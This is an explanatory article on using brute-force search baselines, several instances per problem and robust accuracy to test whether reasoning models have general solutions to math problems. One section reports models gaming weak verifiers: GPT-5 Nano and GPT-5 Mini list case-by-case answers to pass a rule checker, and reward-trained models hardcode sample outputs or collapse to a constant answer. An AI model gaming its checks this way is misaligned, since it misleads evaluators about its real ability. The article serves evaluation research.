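# Brute-force search agents as baselines for judging whether a reasoning model has found the general solution to a math problem

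## General solutions, single instances and exhaustive search

A brute-force search tries candidates one after another until one works. Researchers use it as a baseline when they test language models on mathematics. If the search gets as many right answers as a model, those answers are poor evidence that the model has found the general solution. Search alone is a much less likely explanation when the model solves versions of the problem that the search fails on, though luck or memorization could still explain its success.

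The models under test are mostly reasoning models, which are large language models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, that write out a train of thought before they give a final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds no obvious difference in structure between most of them and earlier chat models. Reasoning models differ in their training. The developers have a model generate several attempts at a problem, score each attempt with a signal from outside the model, and adjust the model so that successful attempts become more probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this method back through several earlier ones. In mathematics the signal can be very simple. DeepSeek's models tried different approaches and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's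 AI models*), so a lucky guess received the same reward as a derivation.

A model's written reasoning shows its method only if the text drives the answer and includes the important steps clearly enough for someone else to follow them to the same result. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested for both properties and concluded that rewarding outcomes alone is not enough to ensure either. The written reasoning is therefore a clue to the method, and sometimes a good one, but a tester who wants to know what a model can do in general also has to look at its answers to more than one version of a problem.

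### Families and instances

Contest problems usually use specific numbers. One such problem is to find the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaces the 1s with a symbol, giving ||x| − a| + ||y| − a| ≤ a. The version with the symbol is a *problem family*. Substituting a value for the symbol gives an *instance*, a concrete problem with one answer.

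The region consists of four squares standing on their corners, one in each quadrant. Each has area 2a², so the total is 8a². That formula is a *general solution*, meaning a procedure that gives a valid answer for every allowed value of the parameters. For the original problem, with a = 1, it gives 8. But a model that wrongly believed the area was 8a would also answer 8, as would one that remembered the number from the contest's answer key. Only an instance with a different value of a can distinguish the three cases. At a = 3, the general solution gives 72, the wrong formula gives 24, and the remembered answer is still 8.

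How often a wrong method gives a right answer depends heavily on the problem. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) found this in an artificial setting. It changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by letting + mean multiplication, and asked models to calculate under the new rules. In one condition the models got neither an explanation of the rule nor any examples, so they couldn't know what it was. Most still scored close to 20%, because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the same answer as the altered kind, as with 2 + 2, which is 4 whether one adds or multiplies. When questions with such coincidences were removed, no model scored above 0.4%. The rate of coincidence ranged from zero, for a rule that flips the sign of the result, to 65%, for a rule that shifts the digits around.

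A model can solve several instances of a problem from memory. One family of olympiad problems asks for a number of sequences in which the entry in position j (counting from 0) equals the number of times j appears in the sequence. For example, (1, 2, 1, 0) has one 0, two 1s, one 2 and no 3s. OpenAI's o1 solved three of four instances by recognising the sequences as the well-known "self-describing numbers", such as 1210 and 3211000, and listing them. It failed at the largest instance, with the parameter at 17, although the same construction still works: m, 2, 1, then zeros with a single 1 in position m. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the case and suggests that the examples on the internet contain only single-digit entries, so they stop where the first entry would reach 10. Despite its three correct answers, o1 probably had not found the general solution.

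The obvious remedy is to test several instances of each family and give credit only when the model solves all of them. Yao and colleagues did this with the 2025 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a strong model of that year, scored 93.4% on the original problems. It averaged 87.0% on the new instances, and 76.7% when it had to get every instance of a problem right. Not all of that drop is evidence of a missing method, because a model that knows the method but occasionally slips in the arithmetic has up to five chances to slip instead of one. But if errors fell independently on 13% of instances, the model would get all five right only about half the time. It did much better than that, so its errors must have clustered on particular problems. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had a general solution to most of the problems but not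 the rest, though some problems may involve more error-prone arithmetic.

### Problems that ask for an object

Contest answers are often small whole numbers, which a model can guess. Balunović and colleagues therefore built their benchmark, MathConstruct, from 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a matrix, a colouring or a sequence. They define a construction problem as a triple (P, θ, V_θ). P is the problem statement, written in ordinary language with symbols, and θ stands for the concrete values that replace the symbols. V_θ is a *verifier*, a program that takes any object o from the set O of possible objects and returns 1 if o meets the conditions of the instance and 0 otherwise. A solution is any o for which V_θ(o) = 1. The model sees the statement with the values filled in, but not the verifier.

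A problem family consists of a fixed statement P and a fixed rule for checking, with parameters θ that vary. The 121 families yield 455 instances. For each family, the problem's author had to make sure that a person could solve the problem with pen and paper. The author also had to write a *reference solution*, a program that computes a valid object for any values of the parameters, so every family has a known general solution.

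Requiring models to produce an object makes a test much harder. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, gave models instances of combinatorial problems and asked them either to produce an object that satisfies the constraints or to report that none exists. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, without extended thinking or tools, was right about whether an object existed in 72.0% of cases, but its full answers passed the check in only 18.5%. A test that asked only whether an object existed would have missed most of those failures.

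The arrangement works because many problems are hard to solve but easy to check, which *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls the generator-verifier gap. That benchmark relies on the gap to grade answers to mostly unsolved problems. But the checks can still be wrong. Some months after publishing MathConstruct, Balunović and colleagues dropped five of its problems and corrected the verifiers of another five.

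### The matrix problem

One problem from the benchmark is simple enough to work through in full. It asks for an n × n matrix, a square table of numbers, with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and rank at most 3. Rank at most 3 means that every row is a sum of constant multiples of the same three rows.

The problem comes from the 2012 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which asked instead for the smallest rank such a matrix can have. The answer is 3 for every n ≥ 3, which a model could easily guess. A 10 × 10 matrix of the right kind has 90 off-diagonal entries and is much harder to guess.

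The general solution is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. For n = 4 this gives

```
0  1  4  9
1  0  1  4
4  1  0  1
9  4  1  0
```

The first two conditions hold at a glance. On the diagonal i equals j, so the entry is 0. Off the diagonal i − j is a non-zero whole number, so its square is positive. For the rank, expand the square:

(i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j²

In row i, as j runs from 1 to n, the first term contributes i² times the row (1, 1, …, 1), the second contributes −2i times the row (1, 2, …, n), and the third contributes the row (1, 4, …, n²). Every row is therefore a combination of the same three rows, so the rank is at most 3 for any n. In the 4 × 4 example, row 2 is 4 · (1, 1, 1, 1) − 4 · (1, 2, 3, 4) + (1, 4, 9, 16) = (1, 0, 1, 4).

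No matrix can do better once n is 3 or more. The official solution from IMC (2012) shows this by looking at the first three rows. Suppose that multiplying them by constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ and adding them up gave a row of zeros. In the first column, row 1 has a zero and rows 2 and 3 have positive numbers, so c₂ and c₃ must have opposite signs or both be zero. The second and third columns impose the same condition on the other two pairs. Three numbers cannot all differ in sign from one another, so all three constants are zero. The three rows are independent and the rank is at least 3. (At n = 2 and n = 3 a matrix has no more than three rows to begin with, so the condition on rank excludes nothing and these instances test very little.)

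The problem needs a verifier rather than an answer key because the matrix (i − j)² is not the only right answer. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) shows more generally that for any real numbers a₁, …, aₙ, the matrix with (aᵢ − aⱼ)² in row i and column j also has rank at most 3. This matrix solves the problem as long as the numbers are all different. Multiplying any row or column by a positive number preserves all three conditions, so it gives further solutions. The verifier accepts all of these matrices.

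### What exhaustive search does in an evaluation

Someone who knows the formula can write down the matrix for n = 10 about as easily as for n = 4, apart from the extra writing. A search must first be limited to a finite range, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 9, because there are infinitely many real numbers. With that range, there are 9¹², or about 280 billion, ways to fill the 12 entries at n = 4, and about 10⁸⁶ ways to fill the 90 entries at n = 10. The formula's entries also go up to 81 at n = 10, so a search limited to single digits would never find that matrix. A search can stop early if it finds a valid matrix, but the procedure gives no guidance on where to look.

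Researchers evaluating models use exhaustive search to find correct answers to small instances, to filter out problems it can solve, and to provide a baseline score to compare with the model's.

Exhaustive search can prove that a problem has no solution of a given size, by checking every candidate of that size without success. Mathematicians use it this way to study Kochen–Specker sets, finite sets of directions in space that matter in the foundations of quantum mechanics. Exhaustive searches had ruled out such sets with fewer than 18 directions, then 22, then 24, and *Climbing the SkyLadder* (2026) raises the bound to 25. The progress comes from techniques for making the search smaller, but each result still covers only the sizes searched. Pati and colleagues use the same kind of proof in grading. Their constraint solvers, which can discard large blocks of candidates without listing them,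 determine whether each instance has a solution, and about 31% of the instances have none.

Checking small cases can also expose a false formula, but it cannot prove that a formula holds for every n. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) says of its own checks that "they confirm a pattern, not a theorem". For one set of results, its checks against brute-force counts stop at n = 8 because the work grows like n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. That is 40,320 at n = 8 and about 21 trillion at n = 16.

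Brute-force search can filter out problems that need no insight. Balunović and colleagues read around 3,500 competition problems and kept 158 for closer review, which included an automated agent that flagged any problem it could solve by brute force. They repaired most of the problems that failed at least one check, either by changing the statement or by choosing different instances, and discarded the 37 they could not repair.

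Of the three roles of brute-force search, only that of competitor bears directly on whether a model has found a general solution. The other two support it: the small-case answers show whether the searcher and verifier work properly, and the filter removes instances on which beating the searcher would mean nothing. The searcher and the model get the same instances, and the same verifier judges both. On the finished MathConstruct benchmark, language models told to use only brute-force search solved fewer than 10% of instances on average. This score is low partly because Balunović and colleagues had already altered the problems that trivial brute force could solve. A searcher's overall score therefore depends a good deal on which instances the benchmark's makers included, so the sizes at which the search succeeds and fails are more informative.

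## Instances that can be solved without the general solution

Many instances of a math problem can be solved without the general solution, so a correct answer to one of them doesn't show that a model has found it. Such an instance is *trivial*, however hard it looks. An instance can be trivial because the problem's condition excludes no candidates at that size, because there are few enough candidates to try one by one, or because the model remembers the answer or has a good chance of guessing it.

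Testers can look for trivial instances by running a *brute-force agent*, a language model instructed to write one unoptimised search program and report its output. Balunović and colleagues gave each program two minutes to run and did not let the agent revise it afterwards. Such an agent readily exposes empty conditions and small search spaces. It exposes guessable answers only sometimes and never exposes remembered answers, so testers need other checks for those.

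### Empty conditions and small search spaces

The matrix problem (zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers elsewhere, rank at most 3) is trivial in both of these ways at small sizes. At n = 2 and n = 3, every matrix meets the rank condition, so a model could write 1 in every off-diagonal place and be right. From n = 4 onwards, the same answer is wrong because the matrix has rank n. A search that starts from 1s solves the two smallest sizes with its first candidate.

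At n = 4 the rank condition rules out most matrices, but search still succeeds. Suppose the program tries the whole numbers from 1 to 9 in order, working row by row and changing the last entry fastest. There are about 280 billion combinations, and the 1,464th is already valid:

```
0  1  1  1
1  0  1  1
1  1  0  3
1  1  6  0
```

The last row is three times the first plus three times the second minus twice the third, so the rank is 3. A computer finds this in a fraction of a second, and the result has no visible connection to the general solution, (i − j)².

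The same program is impractical at n = 5, because its first 280 billion candidates all have 1s throughout the first two rows, apart from the diagonal, and no 5 × 5 matrix that begins that way can meet all the conditions. A program that tried the candidates in a different order might do better, so the size at which an instance stops being trivial depends partly on the search order. Balunović and colleagues leave some margin and start this problem at n = 6.

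An instance with a large parameter can still have a short search. One MathConstruct instance asks for 27 distinct numbers arranged in a circle so that any three neighbours, put in increasing order, are evenly spaced. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the brute-force agent, wrote a program that found such a circle. Given two neighbours a and b, the next number has to be 2b − a, 2a − b or (a + b)/2, so the program has at most three options at each step. Whether this still counts as brute force is debatable. Balunović and colleagues read the correct answers from their brute-force agents and found that most involved either some non-trivial reasoning or luck.

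### Remembered answers

The self-describing sequences, in which the entry in position j is the number of times j appears, show how a brute-force agent can miss a trivial instance. OpenAI's o1 solved three of the four instances, apparently with help from memory. One of the three required ten different sequences. In the instance o1 failed, the parameter reaches 17, which seems to be the number of sequences required.

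If so, it makes sense that o1 failed where it did. Exactly ten such sequences have only single-digit entries, and they are the ten that o1 listed: (1, 2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (2, 1, 2, 0, 0) and seven that follow the general pattern, which begins m, 2, 1, with m running from 3 to 9. A model asked for 17 has to continue the pattern up to m = 16, and the first entry has two digits from m = 10 onward.

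An unoptimised search would fail at ten. The longest of the ten sequences has 13 entries, and there are about 300 trillion ways to fill 13 places with numbers from 0 to 12. At a million candidates a second, trying them all would take almost ten years. So o1 succeeds where the searcher fails, and a tester who looked only at that comparison would count the instance as evidence for a general solution. (One observation would rescue the search. The entries count every place in the sequence, so they must add up to its length, which leaves only 5.2 million candidates. But a program that uses this fact is no longer unoptimised.)

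Memory may not fully explain o1's answer. A self-describing number in the usual sense has at most ten digits, because there are only ten digits to count, but the last three sequences in the answer have 11, 12 and 13 entries. Either o1 had seen longer examples or it extended the pattern slightly by itself.

One of the two main checks for memory is to reword the problem. Balunović and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the statements in their benchmark and compared the scores of 12 models on the two versions. Only o1-mini showed a noticeable difference, of 4.0 percentage points with a margin of 3.6, and this was not significant after correcting for the 12 tests. They did not run the check on o1. The check would probably have missed the self-describing sequences anyway, because rewording detects memory of a particular text, and o1 recognised the mathematical object that the text describes.

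The other check is to change the numbers in the problems. Yao and colleagues compared models' scores on the original problems from the 2023 AMC, an American contest, with their average scores on versions with new values. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 36.9% to 22.7%, while that of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a reward-trained model of the same size, fell only from 73.9% to 72.0%. They take the larger drop as a sign that the Qwen model had memorised problems. That is plausible, although new values can also make the arithmetic harder.

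Changing the numbers in a problem helps only if the answer changes too. One of the AMC problems asks for the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45°. Yao and colleagues chose the slopes in the new versions so that the angle is always 45°, so a model that remembers the original answer gets every version right. Some problems, including five of the 30 in the 2025 AIME, have no numbers that a tester can sensibly vary.

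### Guessable answers

A *constant-answer baseline* is the score of a program that gives the same answer to every instance. On the angle problem, a program that always prints 45 scores 100%. The baseline takes almost no compute and catches families that a search might miss.

On MathConstraint, a program that always answers "impossible" scores 30.7%, the share of instances with no solution. The grader compares a verdict of "impossible" with the solver's verdict and requires no proof, so a model that fails to find an object and answers "impossible" earns full credit whenever none exists. Without tools, three of the 12 models that Pati and colleagues tested scored below 30.7%: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (24.9%), Claude 4.6 Sonnet (18.5%) and Llama 3.3 70B (8.5%). These models weren't exploiting this loophole. Sonnet, for example, recognised only 16.8% of the impossible instances.

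A brute-force agent can identify an impossible instance only if it is small enough to search completely. On larger impossible instances, the agent runs out of time, but a model that always answers "impossible" still gets the point.

A constant answer can solve far more than 30.7% of instances. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on logical formulas built from many small conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. The models had to decide whether some choice of true and false meets all the conditions at once. When a random formula has few conditions for its number of variables, the answer is nearly always yes, so a program that always outputs "satisfiable" is nearly always right. Many models tended to give that answer and scored highly as a result.

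Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and the other not, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer gets half of the individual formulas right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs on average. Models that scored higher on the pairs also tended to be better at finding truth values that satisfied a formula, which suggests that scoring by pairs comes closer to measuring whether a model can solve the formula.

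Tests of AI agents have the same weakness. τ-bench measures how well an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules. In some tasks the agent should refuse, for instance when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The grader mostly checks that the database ends up in the right state. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

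### How MathConstruct screened its instances

Balunović and colleagues dealt with guessing mainly through their choice of problems. They wanted a large space of possible objects and generally avoided problems whose answer is a single integer. When a contest problem asked for the largest or smallest value of a quantity, they asked instead for an object that attains it, as in the matrix problem. When a problem asked for a proof that infinitely many solutions exist, they asked for a given number of solutions.

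The sizes were chosen to avoid empty conditions and short searches. Each problem comes with a small program that draws the problem's parameters from a set range, which generally leaves out values at which the problem degenerates, such as n = 2 in the matrix problem. The automated brute-force agent served as a further check.

Problems could stay in the benchmark if an agent solved them by searching small cases and generalising from the results. Balunović and colleagues regard that as meaningful reasoning, which is fair, but it means a model can solve some of the problems by finding the pattern in a few examples.

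Two further checks guard against the opposite error, in which a model knows the method but fails for some other reason. The reviewers re-examined any problem whose reference solution was longer than 4,000 characters. They also gave a language model the solution to each problem and confirmed that it could then produce an answer the verifier accepted. A problem that failed this check might have had unclear formatting instructions or a faulty verifier.

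None of these steps removes problems that a model might remember, and the self-describing sequences stayed in. Giving credit only when a model solves all four instances limits how much such problems can inflate scores, because o1 then gets nothing for the self-describing sequences instead of 75%.

### Case-by-case answers under reward training

Some models give answers that cover only the cases they are given, and training that rewards answers for passing an automatic check can teach them to do this. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 tasks from SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles introduced in *SLR* (2025) with 20 levels of difficulty. Each task describes some trains and gives the direction of each, east or west. The model must write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries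 a red car".

A simple checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the task and compares the results with the given directions. A model can pass without finding any rule by listing each train's direction, as in "train0 goes east, train1 goes east". GPT-5 Mini did this openly. GPT-5 once made the list look like a rule, in which a train goes east if it has one of several cars named in the answer.

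To catch answers that list names instead of giving a real rule, Helff and colleagues checked each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars but leaving their colours and other properties alone. Only a real rule still works after the renaming. This is close to testing a model on fresh parameters, except that the model answers once and only the check changes.

GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in its series, gave answers that passed the simple check but failed the second one on 368 of the 1,000 tasks. On the 250 hardest tasks, it did so 184 times and found a real rule only 3% of the time. With the simple check alone, it would have scored about 77% on those tasks. The full GPT-5 gave only four answers in the whole test that passed the simple check but failed the second.

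GPT-5 Mini gave more lists at higher reasoning settings, with none at low, 32 at medium and 83 at high. But the share of the hardest tasks for which it found a real rule also rose, from 8% to 44%, so the extra effort did not go only into shortcuts. The models that Helff and colleagues class as not trained on checked rewards, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, gave no lists. They had many chances to do so, since GPT-4o found a rule for just 1% of the hardest tasks.

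OpenAI's training methods are not public, so these comparisons cannot establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Olmo-3 7B, an open model, that differed only in the checker used to compute the reward. In the copy trained with the simple checker, rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500, this copy earned about 3.5 points more out of 10 from the simple check than from the stricter check, which uses new names. In the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

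The experiment shows that training with a weak checker can lead a model to list cases, but not that reward-trained models generally do so. On the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which uses the same test, seven of the 56 entries account for 1,075 of the 1,143 case-by-case answers. All seven are OpenAI models at particular reasoning settings. Thirty entries have none, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer GPT-5.4 Mini.

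Similarly, a model asked to write a program can store the sample answers in it instead of computing them. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual review of 700 programs from a reward-trained model. Fifty-six contained memorised sample answers, and four more gave a constant or similarly trivial guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, and the remaining one also contained a correct general algorithm. In this case, testing on fresh instances was enough to keep the shortcut from inflating the score.

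Rewards can also teach a model to give the same answer to every problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a program has a bug. A model that answers "buggy" must also give an input, and it gets a reward r only if the program fails on that input. The answer "correct" always gets a reward b, because no test can confirm it. If a model finds a failing input with probability p, answering "buggy" earns pr on average, so training should favour "correct" on every program once b exceeds pr.

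The results largely supported this, both for code and for the logic and arithmetic tasks that Bottman and Oblomkov built in the same way. No run with pr greater than b collapsed into the constant answer. Most runs with pr well below b did, but a few with pr just under b avoided this because the model improved at the task quickly enough. Raising r too far caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, two code models classified about half of the correct programs as buggy.

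## Comparing a model with brute force as instances grow

Balunović and colleagues gave Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and a search program the same problems at many sizes to see where the model's results differed from the program's.

### The size experiment

The comparison used ten MathConstruct problems on which Flash Thinking did reasonably well, with 24 instances of each, or 240 in all. These included trivially small and impractically large instances, which the benchmark normally leaves out. Flash Thinking worked out its answers in writing, without running code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a brute-force agent, attempted the same instances, and the reference solutions represented someone who already knew the general method.

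The parameter n means something different in each problem, so Balunović and colleagues measured an instance's size by the number of characters in its reference solution. In the matrix problem, for example, the entries of (i − j)² have 42 digits in total at n = 6, the smallest size the benchmark's code generates, and 782 at n = 20, the largest.

The reference solutions scored 100% at every size. The brute-force agent succeeded only on very small instances, where the problem often becomes trivial. Flash Thinking scored close to 100% on the trivial instances, stayed fairly steady over the benchmark's normal range of sizes, and then declined. Balunović and colleagues attribute the decline to longer answers and larger numbers, which give a model more chances to make mistakes.

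The normal range gives the most evidence about the model's method. The brute-force agent was already failing there, but the model's accuracy depended little on instance size. If the model had only been searching, its accuracy should have dropped quickly as instances grew. In the matrix problem, with entries from 1 to 9, going from n = 6 to n = 7 multiplies the number of candidates by about 280 billion.

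An instance with a longer answer can be easier to search, so the length of the reference solution is only a rough guide to search difficulty. One MathConstruct problem asks for a positive integer n with exactly 60 divisors between √n and 2√n. One valid answer has only 13 digits, but a program that GPT-4o wrote to try every integer below a million ran out of time. Sonnet's program found the circle of 27 numbers, which takes about 100 characters to write out.

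Grouping instances by length can also change the mix of problems from one size group to the next, because some problems have few short instances and others have few long ones. Part of the decline could come from that change. A separate curve for each problem would avoid this, but 24 instances spread over all sizes leave only a few answers at each point. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a better design in this respect, using simple tasks such as addition and generating 100 random instances at each size from 2 to 500.

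### How much a single result should count

Suppose a tester is choosing between two explanations of a model's answers: either it has the general solution, or it only searches. Let g(n) be the probability that a model with the general solution answers an instance of size n correctly, and let b(n) be the same probability for a searcher. Bayes' rule then gives the change in the odds that the model has the general solution:

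- after a correct answer, multiply the odds by g(n) / b(n);
- after a wrong answer, multiply the odds by (1 − g(n)) / (1 − b(n)).

The table uses invented probabilities that roughly follow the shape of the curves in the experiment.

| Size | g(n) | b(n) | A correct answer multiplies the odds by | A wrong answer multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.02 | 35 | 0.31 |
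| Large | 0.05 | 0 | no finite limit | 0.95 |

If the probability that the model has found the general solution starts at 50%, a correct answer to a small instance raises it only to 51%, so the test is hardly worth running. A correct answer to a middle-sized instance raises it to 97%, and a wrong one lowers it to 23%.

Wrong answers to small instances are quite informative but rare. After one, the probability that the model has the general solution falls to 29%. A model with the general solution gives a wrong answer to a small instance only 2% of the time, and a brute-force searcher only 5%.

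On a large instance, a correct answer would show that the model has the general solution, since in this example a searcher never succeeds. But a model with the general solution succeeds only one time in 20, so the tester should expect a wrong answer under either explanation, and getting one changes the odds little. It would take about 23 wrong answers at the large size to lower the odds as much as one wrong answer at the middle size.

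The zero in the table may also be too low. A searcher that fails 24 times out of 24 could still have a success rate as high as 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Counting the candidates often justifies a much lower figure, but rarely exactly zero, because a program can succeed by luck. If b(n) were 0.001 at the large size, a correct answer would multiply the odds by 50, which is strong evidence but not much stronger than a correct answer at the middle size.

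These factors can be multiplied together for several instances only if, under each explanation, success on one instance doesn't make success on the next more likely. Two correct answers at the middle size would then multiply the odds by 35 × 35, or 1,225. But if a searcher finds a trick that solves one instance, the same trick may well solve the next, and the second success then adds little evidence.

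The calculation also leaves out memory, which probably helped o1 with the self-describing sequences. To compare the general solution with memory, the tester has to replace b(n) with the probability that memory alone would give a correct answer. If that probability is 0.9 and g(n) is 0.98, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the general solution by only 1.09.

### Robust accuracy

Most evaluations don't have 24 instances of each problem. MathConstruct normally has about four, and Balunović and colleagues summarise its results in two ways. *Average accuracy* is the share of a problem's instances that a model answers correctly, averaged over all problems. *Robust accuracy* is the share of problems for which the model answers every instance correctly. They reason that a person who has found the general solution can solve any instance, so a model should have to do the same.

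OpenAI's o3-mini had the best scores in the original evaluation, with an average accuracy of 60.5% and a robust accuracy of 41.3%. It solved every instance of 50 of the 121 problems. On the other 71, it got about a third of the instances right.

If o3-mini had a 60.5% chance of success on every instance, independently of the others, its robust accuracy would be about 15%, or 18 problems. This is because there are 455 instances, or 3.76 per problem on average, and 0.605^3.76 is about 0.15. The actual number is 50 problems, so o3-mini's successes are concentrated on certain problems.

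General solutions would cause this bunching, but so would ordinary differences in difficulty. Suppose that each problem has four instances, and that a model has a 95% chance of solving each instance of half the problems and a 26% chance of solving each instance of the rest. Its average accuracy is 60.5%. It solves all four instances of an easier problem with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, and of a harder one with probability 0.26⁴, or 0.5%. Robust accuracy is therefore 41%, almost exactly o3-mini's score. The model could do this well on the easier half because it knows a general solution and occasionally makes a mistake, or because those problems have so many valid answers that a rough approach usually finds one.

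The successes of the brute-force agents are bunched too. Sonnet's agent had an average accuracy of 9.9% and a robust accuracy of 2.5%, which is three problems. At a uniform 9.9%, it would solve four instances out of four only about once in 10,000 problems. (Some of the three may have had fewer than four instances, which would make this less surprising.)

Sonnet's search agent solved every instance of only three problems, so at least 47 of the 50 problems that o3-mini solved completely include an instance on which the agent failed. This is better evidence against simple search as an explanation for o3-mini's results than its 41.3% score alone. It would be better still to know which instances those were, and whether the agent failed because of their size or a mistake in its program.

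Occasional slips also lower a model's robust score more as the number of instances grows. A model that applies a general solution correctly 90% of the time gets all four instances right only 66% of the time. With 24 instances, even a model that is right 98% of the time has only a 62% chance of getting them all right. Robust scores from benchmarks with different numbers of instances are therefore hard to compare.

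The number of instances per problem can also vary within a benchmark. Yao and colleagues made 130 questions from the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, which is consistent with one instance for each of the five problems without numbers to vary and five for each of the rest. A model needs only one correct answer to get full credit on a single-instance problem.

Yao and colleagues have a good way to reduce the effect of luck in a single run. They collect several responses to each instance, then repeatedly pick one response per instance at random and check whether all the picks for a problem are correct. The robust score is the average share of problems that pass over many rounds, and the variation between rounds shows how much the score depends on chance. In their test on the 2023 AMC, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B averaged 27.4% but had a robust score of only 3.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points,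 so most of its correct answers were on problems it could not solve reliably across instances.

### Weak points in the comparison

The size experiment compares Flash Thinking with a search program written by Sonnet, a weaker model. When both models answered MathConstruct in writing, Flash Thinking averaged 28.8% and Sonnet 5.0%. The choice of model also affects brute force, since GPT-4o's brute-force agent averaged 7.0% and Sonnet's 9.9%. The agent may fail because of a bug or a badly chosen range of candidates, and a better programmer might have succeeded with the same method. It would be fairer if the tested model wrote the search program, or if a person wrote it and checked it on small instances with known answers.

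Besides the two-minute limit, the agent's Python programs were restricted to one processor core and one gigabyte of memory. They could still search far more candidates than a model can in writing. At a million candidates a second, a program tries 120 million in two minutes. Flash Thinking's longest outputs ran to more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), which is room for about 10,000 candidates at ten tokens each. On the self-describing sequences, Flash Thinking did try to search exhaustively, but it made mistakes in working through the cases. If the only alternative to a general solution is blind search in writing, the program's b(n) is probably too high a baseline, and the comparison understates the evidence for a general solution.

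But a model can narrow its search. In another MathConstruct problem, the task is to place 22 rooks on a 22 × 22 board, one in each row and column, so that no 5 × 5 square is empty. There are 22!, or about 10²¹, ways to place one rook in each row and column. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model that was allowed to run code, considered only arrangements that put the rook of row i in column (a × i mod 22) + 1, where "mod 22" means the remainder after division by 22. It ran programs with a = 3, 7 and 9, and the last one worked.

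This is a search with at most 21 multipliers to try. An unoptimised program's success rate is weak evidence of how likely such a search is to succeed, so b(n) can be far too low. Running the same program for longer would not necessarily fix this. Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, raised the time limit of a set of search programs from 10 seconds to 600. In eight families of construction problems, the results improved by less than 10% on every instance measured. The extra time helped more in a problem about placing points so that no three form a very small triangle.

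The rook problem also shows how a method can work for some sizes without being a general solution. At n = 25, again with no empty 5 × 5 square allowed, no multiplier a works. If the left and right edges of the board are joined, the five rooks in any five neighbouring rows can keep every gap below five empty columns only if they are spaced exactly five columns apart. That would require a to be a multiple of 5, which would put rooks from different rows in the same column. So there is always a run of at least five empty columns.

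Moving down one row shifts this run sideways by *a* columns. There are 21 sets of five neighbouring rows, and the edge of the board can break up the run in at most four of them, so at least 17 sets each contain an empty 5 × 5 square.

A valid arrangement exists at n = 25, with a rook in row 5i + j + 1 and column 5j + i + 1 for all i and j from 0 to 4. A model that relied on multipliers would solve the instance at n = 22, where a naive search is unlikely to succeed, but fail at n = 25. A tester who saw only the result at n = 22 would probably overrate the method. Testing several sizes helps if they include the ones where a partial method is likely to fail.

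The choice of problems also limits the experiment. Flash Thinking had a robust accuracy of 12.4%, or 15 problems out of 121, and Balunović and colleagues chose ten on which it did reasonably well. This was sensible because a model that fails at every size leaves nothing to compare. But the resulting curve only describes the model on problems it handles reasonably well, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model finds general solutions. The selection may also favour problems that the model remembers. The 240 instances come from only ten problems, so one or two unusual problems could noticeably change the curve.

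The reference solution's perfect score is a demanding standard because a computer program produced it. A person who knew the formula might well make a mistake when writing out the 400 entries of a 20 × 20 matrix, so a score below 100% on large instances is weak evidence that a model lacks the general solution.

### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since the original experiment. In September 2025, Balunović and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 82.0% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but they did not report its robust accuracy, which could fall anywhere in a wide range. If every problem had four instances, GPT-5 could have solved every instance of 82% of the problems and none of the rest, for a robust accuracy of 82%. It could also have missed exactly one instance on 72% of the problems, for a robust accuracy of 28%.

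Balunović and colleagues released per-instance results for 19 models answering in writing and ten using code, with GPT-5 correct on 81.1% of instances. No one appears to have published a new brute-force baseline for MathConstruct, or repeated the size experiment, with newer models. Newer models are better programmers and might write better searches, even when told not to optimise them, so comparing GPT-5 with the old baseline of 9.9% could exaggerate the difference between reasoning and search.

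*ComBench* (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on olympiad combinatorics problems and used a program to check the objects they constructed. It examines whether models that can prove a result can also construct the object, but it doesn't measure how their success changes with instance size.

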